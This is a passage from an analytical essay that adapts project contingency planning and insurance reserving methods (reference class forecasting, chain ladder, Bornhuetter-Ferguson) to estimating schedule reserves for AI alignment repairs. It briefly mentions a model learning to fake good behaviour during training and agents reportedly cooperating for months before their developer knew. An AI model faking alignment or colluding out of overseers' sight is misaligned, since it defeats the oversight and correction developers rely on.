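When a risk has been identified, a manager also has alternatives to paying for the damage. The National Research Council's *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (2005) advises project owners not to treat contingency as their first choice, since they can often reduce a risk instead. An AI developer that expects a cyber-capable model can harden its cluster against it. For a problem it has not identified, the developer can only improve general defences and hold resources in reserve.

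### Whether alignment problems arrive together

Correlation between cost items has little effect on the median cost estimate but a much larger effect on the upper end of the range. In GAO's example of an airframe budget, adding a correlation of 0.9 between related items raised the median cost only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but it raised the 80th-percentile cost by $24 million. Estimators often have no data from which to calculate a correlation. A handbook from NASA and the US Defense Department recommends a default of 0.3, and academic proposals have ranged from 0.25 to 0.63.

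One reason to doubt a low figure for AI is that alignment methods may fail together. Developers typically use several methods at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether this hope is justified by checking seven methods against seven general conditions in which a method might fail. They calculate that if ten methods each failed 10% of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

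In one assessment, the three methods that are cheapest to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. These methods are training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker model or a person to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a model learned early to fake good behaviour, if it generalised badly from its alignment training, or if checking a task proved no easier than doing it. Other combinations overlap less. For example, debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations, have mostly different weaknesses.

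Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reached these judgements by argument and did not measure how often any method fails, so the analysis cannot supply a correlation coefficient. But it suggests that a developer relying on the three cheap methods should treat 0.3 as a low setting for the correlation, because one underlying weakness could produce several of the problems on its list at the same time. Schedules can be affected in the same way. In July 2026, one incident led to a stop in OpenAI's research clusters and held up many separate workloads.

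Correlation also changes how often a reserve is needed and how much of it is used. In the ten-risk example with independent risks, there is an 11% chance that none of them occurs. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard statistical model puts that chance at about 40%. The reserve therefore goes unused far more often, but losses are larger when they occur. If all ten risks had a single cause, there would be an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 30 weeks. The 80% confidence level would then technically require no reserve. A developer that expects shared causes should therefore consider the size of the worst outcomes as well as a chosen confidence level.

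A company running several projects can pool their reserves, but only if the projects do not fail together. Koellner and Peeples prove that, for independent projects with bell-curve costs, the sum of the separate 80% budgets is always more than the portfolio needs for 80% confidence. Four projects like the one above would hold 36.8 weeks of reserve in total if each kept its own, but would need only 30.4 if they shared one. The separate reserves would give the portfolio about 95% confidence, close to the figure in research that GAO cites. Pooling saves less as the correlation between projects rises, so it would probably save less for models trained in the same clusters with the same methods than for buildings on different sites.

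### Sizing the whole reserve from past overruns

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a group of colleagues were writing a school curriculum and estimated that they needed about two more years. Kahneman asked the group's curriculum expert how other teams had fared at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet the expert's own estimate, made minutes earlier, had been in line with everyone else's. The project took eight years. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the project's own details the inside view, and one based on comparable cases the outside view.

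Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Work out how far each one overran its approved budget or schedule, and arrange the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and add the corresponding percentage to the new project's estimate.

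Past overruns include the cost of strikes, design errors, bad soil and everything else that went wrong, whether or not anyone had listed it as a risk. The planner does not need to know what the surprises were, which is the method's main attraction for unidentified problems. Because the result covers the whole reserve, adding a separate contingency for listed risks would count them twice.

Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published the best-known data in 2002, covering 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in nearly nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and they found no sign of improvement over 70 years. Critics, notably Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object to measuring overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. Projects often change after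 that decision, so part of the overrun pays for a bigger project. The early baseline is still the relevant one for a developer, which has to set its reserve at about that point, but the developer should separate the cost of fixing problems from the cost of expanding the project.

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport published recommended budget increases based on this work. Three rows show how much a planner should add for a given chance of staying within budget.

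| Chance of staying within budget | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 80% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 90% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

An early application was to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base estimate of about £255 million and added 25% for contingency, bringing the total to about £320 million. Based on the rail figures, the project needed a budget of about £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

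The UK Treasury uses a simpler version for other kinds of public project. Its 2003 guidance on optimism bias, planners' tendency to underestimate cost and delay, draws on a review of 50 large projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald. Planners start with the upper percentage for their type of project and reduce it as they show they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns. The range for standard buildings is 1 to 4% on duration and 2 to 24% on capital cost. For equipment and development projects, the category that includes new software, it is 10 to 54% on duration and 10 to 200% on capital cost.

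### Averages and very large overruns

In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 IT projects had overrun their budgets by 27% on average. One in six had overrun by an average of 200%, which implies that the rest finished slightly under budget on average. Adding a 27% reserve to every project would therefore have been more than most of them needed, while leaving those with the largest overruns far short.

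Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. One standard model, the Pareto distribution, shows how badly an average can mislead. It gives the chance that an overrun exceeds *x* as:

(*m* / *x*)^*α*

Here *m* is the smallest overrun and *α* controls how quickly large ones become rare. Suppose *m* is one week and *α* is 1.2. The median overrun is then 1.8 weeks, the 80% level is 3.8 weeks and the 95% level is about 12 weeks. The average is 6 weeks, above 88% of all cases, because a few enormous overruns pull it up. A planner with five or ten past projects would usually have none of those in the sample and so calculate an average well below 6. If *α* is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of real cases does not converge however many the planner collects.

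Percentiles are safer because a single enormous overrun does not move the 80% level much, but that level also excludes the worst fifth of cases. A larger reserve is a poor way to handle a small chance of a delay lasting years. The developer instead needs a point at which it will abandon or redesign the project, and the percentile helps by marking where the reserve ends.

### How the methods have performed

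In 2004 Scott Burroughs and Gob Juntima compared the contingencies set for industrial projects with the amounts the projects needed. Both worked for Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that keeps a large database of such projects. They looked at fixed percentages, expert judgement, risk analysis (mostly Monte Carlo simulation) and regression, which predicts the amount from features such as how well a team has defined its project. Contingency estimates had become less accurate over time, even as more teams used risk analysis. Risk analysis did worst on poorly defined projects, where Burroughs and Juntima called its results a disaster and regression did better.

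Teams chose their own methods, so the projects that used risk analysis may have differed in other ways, and the consultancy had a commercial interest in methods that rely on a database like its own. Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. When a project is poorly defined, many of its risks are missing from the list, so the simulation leaves them out. In AACE International's scheme, the estimates that companies use to approve a budget are normally made when a project is 10 to 40% defined. An AI developer that expects to change its training data, rewards and tools during the project may well have defined less of it than that.

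John Hollmann, a cost consultant, reports in *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets* that large projects in the chemical process industries overrun their approved budgets by 21% on average, even after spending their contingency. One in ten of these large projects overruns by more than 70%, while small projects tend to finish under budget. The 21% average reflects both unlisted risks and optimism about listed ones, so it is at most a rough upper limit on the average cost of the unlisted risks. It is still two to four times the customary management reserve of 5 to 10%.

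In the most direct test of reference class forecasting, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it in 2016 with Monte Carlo simulation and other common methods on data from real projects. They found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration, which supports using it where good records of similar projects exist.

NASA has tried the most ambitious policy, budgeting projects by their joint cost and schedule confidence level, the estimated probability that a project will finish within its budget and on time. Its projects had typically begun with budgets at about the 20% confidence level. According to a 2015 review by the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency began using probabilistic estimates in 2006 and formally adopted the joint level in 2009. *NID 7120.122*, a NASA policy directive, sets the normal level at 70% and requires a written justification for anything lower.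 If cost and schedule were independent, a project would need about 84% confidence in each to reach 70% for both. The real requirement is lower because late projects usually cost more as well.

Cost growth fell after the change. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018) compared science missions before and after the change in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* and concluded that it had worked as intended. In 2014, average cost growth was 3% and the average launch delay was under three months, according to GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management*.

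GAO's averages leave out the James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA approved before the 2009 policy and which cost enough to dominate the averages. In 2011 NASA used a joint confidence analysis to set a new plan, with a cost of about $8.8 billion and a 2018 launch. The telescope went over budget again and launched in December 2021. Leaving out the largest overrun makes sense for judging how a typical project is managed, but a reserve also has to cover unusual projects.

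Comparisons over time have other weaknesses. NASA changed more than one policy in those years, and no similar group of missions kept the old rules. *The Efficacy of NASA's Joint Confidence Level Policy* (2019) compares missions approved before the policy with missions both approved and launched after it. The later group therefore excludes some of the worst cases, missions that are running years late and have not launched.

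Overruns could also shrink simply because budgets grew. A budget at the 70% level is larger than one at the 20% level, so the same final cost produces a smaller overrun, and NASA's missions may not have become any cheaper. The reserve would still have succeeded, since its purpose is to let a project absorb trouble without breaking its plan, but the figures do not show which part of the policy reduced the overruns.

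Using a joint confidence level also does not show that lists of risks work, because the level can come from two kinds of analysis. A bottom-up analysis simulates every task and listed risk in the project's schedule. *Parametric Joint Confidence Level Analysis* (2024) presents a quicker, top-down analysis based on the characteristics of the project as a whole, and illustrates it with one successful case, NASA's MAVEN Mars orbiter. Butts and Linton proposed a hybrid at a 2009 symposium, where they reviewed NASA's whole estimating record in *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox: A History of Denial*. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Guidance Note 3A* includes a hybrid that uses a parametric estimate for general uncertainty and adds expected values for project-specific risks. This division seems well suited to AI if the developer has past projects from which to estimate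 general uncertainty.

### Choosing a reference class for AI training

The natural reference class would be earlier training projects of similar scale, with records of when each was planned to finish, when it actually finished and what caused the difference. AI developers have published hardly any such records. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the schedules that their 2026 pauses disrupted.

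Other cases are no better as a sample. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to run more safety tests. It had planned to release the model the following week but released it on 5 August, about three weeks late. The concern was mainly misuse by other people, not misalignment. Meta delayed its Behemoth model the same year because, according to press reports, it had not improved enough. Developers keep much better records of hardware faults, so they can evidently track such disruptions. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unplanned.

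A small class of past projects could still be useful. If the next project is like a random draw from the same class as *n* earlier ones, the chance that its delay will exceed the longest so far is 1 / (*n* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. With four past projects, a reserve equal to the longest delay therefore has an 80% chance of being enough. Reaching 90% takes nine past projects, and 95% takes nineteen. This method does not estimate how long a record-breaking delay would be, and if the distribution has a heavy tail, it could be many times the old record.

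The known pauses do not meet the condition. They became public because something went wrong, while projects that finished on time are missing, so the class is biased towards long delays. Two of the pauses hit the same company within two months, after related failures, so they are closer to one observation than two. Using the longest pause as an 80% reserve would give a false impression of precision.

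Even with a full record, developers and critics would disagree about whether the next model belongs in the reference class. A developer can argue that it has fixed the faults behind earlier delays. OpenAI has rebuilt its clusters and extended its monitoring since August, so a repeat of the July incident should be less likely and less disruptive. Flyvbjerg answers that planners nearly always regard their own project as unique and are usually wrong about what follows from that. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it was confident in its guardrails in August 2026, about two weeks before it disclosed a pause of its own.

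The next model may also cause longer delays than earlier ones did. It may work for longer without supervision, hide its faults better or fail in a way that takes a new kind of research to repair. A 70-year record is informative for roads because those built in 1990 and 2000 pose much the same engineering problems, but models from 2024 and 2026 have less in common. Past delays therefore seem a better guide to the minimum reserve than to the maximum, and a developer that wants to reserve less should have to explain which causes of delay have gone and why no new ones will replace them.

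One way round the shortage is to use a broader class of projects. For a 26-week training project, the Treasury's range for equipment and development gives an extra 2.6 to 14 weeks. The 80% level for the ten listed risks, at a correlation of 0.3, was 12.1 weeks, which leaves little or nothing for unlisted problems unless the developer plans near the top of the Treasury's range or beyond it. But the Treasury's figures come from British public projects of the 1980s and 1990s, whose delays had causes such as poor contracts and changing requirements. A developer can use them to spot a reserve that looks far too small, but not to decide whether an AI project needs 10 weeks or 20.

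AI developers are better placed than outsiders to estimate the reserve they need. A company that has trained dozens of models presumably has the planned and actual dates for most of them, including those that ran without trouble. Smaller runs would have to count for less, since larger models may need larger repairs, but even a dozen complete records would give a firmer estimate than the publicly known pauses do.

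## Insurance reserves for claims not yet reported

Reference class forecasting needs records of finished projects, and AI developers have published almost none. Insurers, however, routinely make estimates from incomplete records. When an insurer closes its accounts for the year, it has heard about only some of that year's accidents, and it estimates the rest from how quickly reports came in for earlier years. A developer that released a model three months ago is in much the same position, because it knows about only some of the model's faults.

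### Debts that nobody has claimed

An insurance policy usually covers events that happen while it is in force. If a worker inhales a toxic solvent in November and falls ill the following March, the company that insured the employer in November owes the money. The debt belongs in its December accounts, even though the company won't hear of the illness until spring. *The Actuary and IBNR*, a 1972 paper by Bornhuetter and Ferguson whose method insurers still use, quotes a New York law that requires reserves for all such losses "whether reported or unreported".

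Actuaries, who estimate what insurers owe, call this debt IBNR, short for incurred but not reported. Owners notice fire and storm damage quickly, so the debt for it is short-lived. Injury and illness can take years to produce a claim, and by 1972 some American insurers each held more than $100 million in IBNR reserves.

IBNR ("incurred but not reported") has two parts. One is the cost of claims that nobody has made yet, which Schlemmer and Tarkowski call pure IBNR in *Reserving in Two Steps*. The other, which actuaries call IBNER ("incurred but not enough reported"), is growth in claims the insurer already knows about, such as a back injury that looked minor until the patient needed surgery. *Separating True IBNR and IBNER Claims* (Schnieper, 1991) splits each year's change in the total into the cost of new claims and the rise or fall in the cost of old ones. Bornhuetter and Ferguson saw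 "no rational basis" for companies' practice of reserving only for unreported claims.

An undiscovered failure mode in a released model corresponds to pure IBNR (claims incurred but not reported). A repair that engineers expected to take a week but that has occupied a team for two months corresponds to growth in a known claim. Bornhuetter and Ferguson thought an insurer could set its total reserve without separating the two, but they recommended tracking them separately as a "report card" on the claims department. A developer could do the same to see whether its engineers habitually underestimate repairs.

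The comparison is loose in one respect, because an injured worker can sue for payment, whereas a developer can often leave a minor fault unfixed. A budgeting forecast should therefore count only the kinds of problem that the developer would feel obliged to fix.

### Built models and planned models

Insurers also reserve for accidents that have not happened yet. Suppose a company sells a one-year policy on 1 October and closes its accounts on 31 December. Any accidents from October to December have already happened, whether or not anyone has reported them, but the company must also cover accidents from January to September. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules on how much money insurers must hold, insurers reserve for these two periods separately. According to *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*, a guide by a working party of British actuaries (Dreksler, Allen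 and colleagues, 2015), the claims provision covers events before the accounting date and the premium provision covers later events on policies already sold.

For an AI developer, the claims provision corresponds to faults in models it has already built, and the premium provision to faults in models it has not yet built. Past discovery patterns help the developer estimate how many faults remain in existing models, because some have already surfaced. For a planned model, the developer has to estimate the total before it has seen any. A reserve set at the start of a project is mostly for the planned model, but the budget has to cover both because the same engineers will also be repairing the current one.

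Insurers look ahead only as far as the policies that already bind them. A company that sells annual policies up to a month before cover begins needs to look 13 months ahead, according to Dreksler and colleagues. No contract obliges an AI developer to build its next model, so the developer has to choose its own cut-off. It could reasonably count only the models to which it has already assigned chips and staff.

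### A triangle of problems

Suppose a developer has released four generations of a model, one each quarter, and has counted the distinct problems found in each. The hypothetical counts below are cumulative, so each includes the problems from earlier quarters.

| | After 1 quarter | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
| Generation 2 | 12 | 20 | 25 | |
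| Generation 3 | 15 | 24 | | |
| Generation 4 | 20 | | | |

Insurers call this a development triangle. Their triangles usually have a row for each year of accidents and show money as well as counts. The blank cells are for future periods, and the most common way to fill them is the chain ladder method, which assumes that counts for newer generations will grow in the same proportions as counts for older ones.

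Three generations have completed a second quarter. Their combined total rose from 10 + 12 + 15 = 37 problems to 16 + 20 + 24 = 60, a growth factor of 60/37, or 1.62. Two generations have completed a third quarter, and their total rose from 36 problems to 45, a factor of 1.25. Only generation 1 has completed a fourth quarter, and its total rose from 20 problems to 22, a factor of 1.10.

Generation 4 has yet to go through any of the three steps, so its projected total is 20 × 1.62 × 1.25 × 1.10, or about 44.6 problems, of which 24.6 have not been identified.

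| | Found so far | Projected total | Still to surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 22 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Generation 2 | 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Generation 3 | 24 | 33.0 | 9.0 |
| Generation 4 | 20 | 44.6 | 24.6 |
| All | 91 | 127.1 | 36.1 |

The factors also give an estimate of when the problems will surface. About 21 of the 36 should surface in the next quarter, 12 of them in generation 4. This timing is more useful for assigning engineers than the total alone.

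Small changes in the oldest row have large effects. If two more problems had surfaced late in generation 1, bringing its total to 24 instead of 22, the last factor would be 1.20, and the number still to surface would rise from 36 to about 46. The increase is this large because every newer model has yet to pass through the same stage. Bornhuetter and Ferguson called this a snowballing effect. In their example, $200,000 of unexpected late claims raised a growing insurer's required reserve from $1.95 million to $3.04 million.

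The triangle also stops at four quarters, so the calculation treats generation 1's count as final. Actuaries who doubt this add a tail factor for later growth. Mack's *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* includes one in the calculation. A tail factor of 1.05 would add about 6 problems to the 36. The developer would have to guess the factor, since no generation is old enough to estimate it from. Some allowance seems wise, given that OpenAI's agents cooperated for months before the company apparently knew of it.

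### Starting from a prior estimate

Two-thirds of the forecast comes from generation 4, the model with the least data. Each problem found in its first quarter adds 1.23 to the number of later problems the chain ladder projects. If one tester had reported five more problems that quarter, the forecast would have risen from 24.6 to 30.7.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method removes this sensitivity. It starts from a prior, an estimate of the total made without using the generation's own count, and takes from the triangle only the share of problems that usually surfaces later. By the end of the first quarter, a generation has normally revealed 1/(1.62 × 1.25 × 1.10), or about 45%, of its total. The other 55% is still to come. With a prior total of 30 problems, the calculation is:

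30 × (1 − 1/2.23) = 16.5

An estimated 16.5 problems are still to surface in generation 4, compared with 24.6 under the chain ladder, and the forecast for all four generations falls from 36 to 28. Five extra reports in the first quarter would not change the 16.5 estimate.

chainladder-python's *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Technique*, part of the documentation for a reserving program, describes the method as a blend. The new total for generation 4 is 20 + 16.5, or 36.5, which is also what one gets by giving 45% of the weight to the chain ladder's 44.6 and 55% to the prior of 30. As more problems surface, the weight moves to the data. After three quarters the data would have 91% of it, so a poor prior would do little harm by then.

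A prior helps most when a few chance events make up much of the record. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended it for thin or volatile data and for new lines of business, and suggested using it whenever the actuary is in doubt. But it responds slowly to real change. If generation 4 had 20 problems in its first quarter because it is a worse model, the chain ladder's higher projection would be right, and the prior would obscure the increase.

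The choice of prior therefore matters a good deal. The projected totals for the first three generations are 22, 27.5 and 33. A prior of 30 is slightly above their average of 27.5, but the totals have risen by 5.5 each time. Continuing the trend gives a prior of 38.5 and about 21 problems still to surface. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised insurers that cannot select a figure very accurately to choose a high one, within the limits tax authorities would accept. A developer has the same reason to lean towards 38.5, without the tax constraint.

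The method also works for a planned model. None of its problems have surfaced yet, so the share still to come is 100% and the forecast equals the prior. A fifth generation with a prior of 30 would add 30 problems to the 28 expected from the existing four, so more than half of the combined forecast would rest on judgement about a model that does not exist yet.

### How large the error could be

For decades the chain ladder gave a single number with no indication of its accuracy. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, supplied a formula for its typical error. He made three assumptions explicit. The expected count at the next stage is the current count times a fixed factor. The rows of the triangle are independent of one another. And the variance of the next count is proportional to the current one. For one generation, the square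 of the standard error is:

*T*² × Σ (*σ*² / *f*²) × (1/*C* + 1/*S*)

*T* is the generation's projected total, and the sum runs over the stages it has left. At each stage, *f* is the growth factor, *C* is the generation's count at the start (projected if necessary), and *S* is the combined count of the older generations used to calculate *f*. The 1/*C* term accounts for random variation in the generation's later growth, and the 1/*S* term accounts for error in the estimate of *f*.

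The remaining quantity, *σ*², measures how much the growth factor varied among the older generations. Each generation contributes the squared difference between its own growth factor and *f*, multiplied by its starting count. *σ*² is the sum of these contributions divided by one less than the number of generations. The last stage has only one generation, so there is no variation to measure, and Mack extrapolates *σ*² from the earlier stages.

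For generation 4, the formula gives a standard error of about 1 problem on a forecast of 24.6, which is far too small. If problems surfaced independently at a known rate, chance alone would make a count of that size vary by about 5. The error is so low because the formula estimates how much growth can vary only from the invented generations, which grew at almost identical rates.

Four generations of data can establish little, as changing two cells shows. If generation 1 had 12 problems after two quarters instead of 16, and generation 2 had 24 instead of 20, all three factors and every forecast would stay the same, but the standard error for generation 4 would rise from 1 to about 23. The forecast of 24.6 would then be compatible with anything from almost no further problems to nearly 50.

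Real insurance data can be almost as erratic. One of Mack's examples uses nine years of claims on mortgage guarantees. The standard error was 133% of the reserve for the most recent year and 26% for all years together. Other methods applied to the same triangle gave total reserves between 17% and 51% higher than the chain ladder's. Mack's formula also has more support where claims are plentiful. *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound poisson setting* (Engler and Lindskog, 2024) derives it for an insurer whose volume of business grows very large, while a model with 20 known problems is very small.

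Mack warned that his standard errors leave out the chance that the model is wrong or that "the future development may not be in accordance with past experience". Asbestos claims are the insurance industry's most expensive example of losses that didn't follow past experience.

### How asbestos claims overtook the reserves

Asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after someone inhales them. Insurers that sold liability policies to manufacturers in the mid-twentieth century had no asbestos claims in their data, but those policies covered later claims from people exposed while the policies were in force.

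By the 1990s the claims were familiar, and insurers were strengthening their reserves under pressure from regulators and rating agencies. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that some advertised how much they had set aside. Most insurers expected pollution to be the bigger problem and expected asbestos claims to level off and decline by the end of the decade. In 1997 AM Best, a rating agency that specialises in insurers, estimated that asbestos would eventually cost the US industry $40 billion. In 2001 it raised the estimate to $65 billion and calculated that insurers were about $33 billion short.

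AM Best kept raising its estimate of U.S. asbestos insurance losses. It raised the figure to $75 billion in December 2009, citing persistently high annual losses and a growing share of mesothelioma cases, a deadly cancer of the lining of the lungs (Altonji, *Asbestos and Pollution*, 2010). The estimate rose to $85 billion in 2012 (Canadian Underwriter, *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion*, 2012) and $100 billion in 2016 (Canadian Underwriter, *Estimate for net ultimate U.S. asbestos losses increased to US$100 billion*, 2016). Meanwhile, the pollution estimate fell from $56 billion in 2001 to $42 billion in 2009, although insurers had worried more about pollution than asbestos in the 1990s.

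The $100 billion estimate has not changed since 2016. But AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, published in December 2025, reports that new asbestos losses rose 37% in 2024 to $1.5 billion, the highest in five years. It estimates the industry's remaining shortfall at about $3 billion.

Individual reserves did as badly. Equitas, a company set up in 1996 to take over the old liabilities of the Lloyd's of London insurance market, raised its asbestos reserves by 27% in a single year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Equitas Boosts Asbestos Reserves By 27 Percent* (2001). The $2.4 billion increase cancelled out all the gains in the rest of its business. A trust created to compensate people harmed by the products of Johns-Manville, a dominant asbestos producer, had received 150,000 claims by March 1990, 50% more than the highest forecast made when a court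 approved its plan. By then the trust was effectively out of money. It eventually received more than 690,000 claims and cut its payments to 10% and then 5% of each claim's value, according to testimony that Lederer (2005) gave to a US Senate committee.

Slow-developing illness explains only part of this. When the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies with a more distant connection to asbestos, which brought in new insurers. Some claimants reclassified old claims under parts of a policy that had not reached their payment limits. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) found that about 730,000 people had filed claims by 2002, and that people with illnesses other than cancer drove most of the growth. The injuries had already been caused by then, but how many became claims, and who had to pay them, depended on the behaviour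 of courts and lawyers, which insurers could not predict from a triangle of earlier claims.

The surge in asbestos claims was a poor guide to their severity. *Asbestos Reserving Issues* (Bhagavatula, 2010) reports that annual filings rose by 61% between 2000 and 2001, from 63,120 to 101,506, while mesothelioma filings rose by only 6%. Active recruitment of claimants without cancer seems to have stopped in 2003, and their filings with the Johns-Manville trust fell from a peak of 85,000 a year to about 10,000 in both 2004 and 2005. An actuary would have forecast far too many claims by extending the 2001 trend and too few by extending the mid-1990s trend.

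### Adding a loading for events not in the data

Solvency II is meant to make insurers reserve for unforeseen claims like those asbestos caused. It defines an insurer's best estimate as the probability-weighted average of all future payments, which has to include payments for events that have never happened before. Actuaries call these "events not in data" (ENID), and many insurers add an amount for them, known as a loading. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *Calculation of technical provisions and the use of internal models* points out that events can be missing from the data without being extreme or rare. That applies strongly to AI developers, whose records are short enough to omit quite ordinary failures.

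Lloyd's published guidance in 2011 on such loadings, and Dreksler and colleagues reproduce it. The guidance's examples of possible events include harm from nanotechnology, new court rulings and a tsunami hitting Florida. It describes three ways to set the amount of the loading.

An insurer can count how often a new kind of claim, such as asbestos or tainted blood, has appeared over 30 or 40 years and how much each added to reserves. A developer could do the same with its own models. If three of its last twelve models had each produced a kind of problem that no one had described before, and fixing each one took 40% as much effort as all of that model's other repairs, the loading would be 3/12 × 40%, or 10%.

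An insurer can also write down scenarios and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's conceded that realistic figures would be "almost impossible" to assign, and no list of scenarios can be complete. Dreksler and colleagues still see value in bringing staff from different departments together to think of scenarios, because the discussion can expose risks that the ordinary estimate has missed. For a developer, any scenario specific enough for its cost to be estimated would become a listed risk, and its cost would belong in contingency. Leaving that cost in the loading as well would count it twice.

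Lloyd's preferred to fit a curve to past costs, assume that the data leave out the worst cases, and calculate how much those cases would add to the average. The arithmetic is simple if costs follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the costs form a bell curve. The table shows the amount added, called the loading, for three levels of spread and three assumptions about what is missing.

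| Cost of a one-in-six bad case, relative to the median | Worst 1 in 200 missing | Worst 1 in 100 missing | Worst 1 in 20 missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 2.7 times | 6% | 9% | 28% |
| 7.4 times | 39% | 58% | 163% |

Lloyd's suggested assuming that the worst 1 in 200 outcomes are missing, to match the standard insurers use when setting capital. Dreksler and colleagues note that actuaries usually have very little evidence for such a choice. A developer with 20 past repairs on record knows almost nothing about anything rarer than 1 in 20, and its repair costs probably vary more than most insurance claims do. Its position is therefore closest to the bottom right of the table, where a modest change in either assumption moves the loading by tens of percentage points.

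In 2015 Dreksler and colleagues found no consensus on method and knew of no reliable benchmarks. Lloyd's had asked insurers not to treat the figures in its own guidance as benchmarks. Some insurers added nothing because they believed their existing estimates already allowed for such events. In *ENID Loading*, Kirk and Krvavych (2016) still wrote that each insurer had to choose among many approaches. Copying a competitor's percentage would not help much, because two insurers with identical claims may include different things in the estimate to which they add the loading.

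A deeper limitation of a fitted curve is that it extrapolates only from the kinds of events already seen. A curve fitted to industrial accidents in 1950 could have allowed for a factory fire larger than any on record, but not for asbestos, which was a different kind of loss. The historical count handles such losses better because it includes past surprises of every kind, though it includes very few of them.

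The loading is also an average, which suits an insurer better than a developer. A 5% chance of a problem that takes 40 weeks to repair adds 2 weeks to the average, which would be far too little if the problem appeared and unnecessary if it didn't. An insurer can spread such events over many policies and years, and can draw on the capital that Solvency II makes it hold beyond its best estimate. A developer with one large project can do neither, so the loading is a rough estimate of the average repair time over many projects but a poor guide to what this one will need.

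### Whether the triangle carries over to AI

More testing finds problems sooner, and a developer cannot tell from the triangle whether a high early count comes from faster discovery or a worse model. Suppose the developer had doubled its testing of generation 4, so that one quarter covered what used to take two. The 20 problems found would then be comparable with the 16, 20 and 24 found in older generations after two quarters. Only about 7.5 would remain, not 24.6, and generation 4 would look better than generation 3. If the extra testers had instead used a new technique that found faults the old tests could not, the older models would probably contain such faults too, and the forecast for every generation would be too low.

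Insurers face a milder version of this when they change how they process claims. According to *Distribution-Free Calculation*, such a change affects every row of the triangle in the same calendar year, which breaks the assumption that the rows are independent. Mack's longer paper, *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997), includes a test for this, but a triangle with four generations contains only six individual growth rates, too few for the test to detect much. Replacing quarters with a measure of search effort, such as hours of red-teaming or customer use, would probably help more, though it would correct only for the amount of testing and not for a change in technique.

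Severity is harder to correct for. Suppose that 21 of generation 1's 22 problems took two engineer-days each to repair and the other took 400. The average is about 20 days, so the 36 problems still to surface would need about 720 engineer-days. Without the one large repair, the estimate falls to 72. A separate triangle for severe problems would have too little data, as separate capture–recapture counts would. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise actuaries to keep unlike claims apart, but they also quote the actuary Laurence Longley-Cook, who compared statistics to a crumbly loaf that becomes "a useless collection of crumbs" if sliced too many ways. The developer can forecast minor problems with a triangle, but it needs another basis for the severe ones, which will probably use most of the reserve.

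Model generations are also few, and a new one may differ from the last in how developers trained it and what customers use it for. Suppose the final count of problems is 1.5 times the first quarter's count for chat, where problems surface quickly, and 4 times for long agent tasks, where they surface slowly. If one in ten of 20 early reports concerns agents, 15 more reports are still to come, but if half do, 35 are. A triangle built on the older mix would give 15 in both cases. Generations can also inherit faults through shared data and methods, so a discovery in generation 4 may reveal the same fault in generation 3, whereas a car crash this year does not reveal one from last year.

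These weaknesses matter less for generations 2 and 3, which together have only 11.5 problems still to surface, so even a large percentage error would be manageable. For generation 4 and any planned model, Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method with a high prior seems safer, because it does not turn a burst of early testing into a forecast of many more faults. Its estimate still depends heavily on the chosen prior.

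Developers can use later counts to judge that number, but only slowly. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised insurers to compare each period's claims with the forecast and adjust the reserve when the difference was large enough to be credible. For generation 4's second quarter, their method with a prior of 30 predicts about 8 new problems, and the chain ladder predicts about 12. Either count could vary by about 3 by chance, so a count of 10 would fit both forecasts. A developer that releases a model every quarter would release generation 5 before it could tell which forecast for generation 4 was better.

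## Failures that a reserve cannot repair

All the estimates so far assume that a developer can repair a problem once someone finds it. A reserve helps only if someone notices the problem in time, a repair is possible, and the developer has the resources to make it. Ordinary faults usually meet these conditions, but the worst alignment failures may not.

### From a withdrawn release to a loss of control

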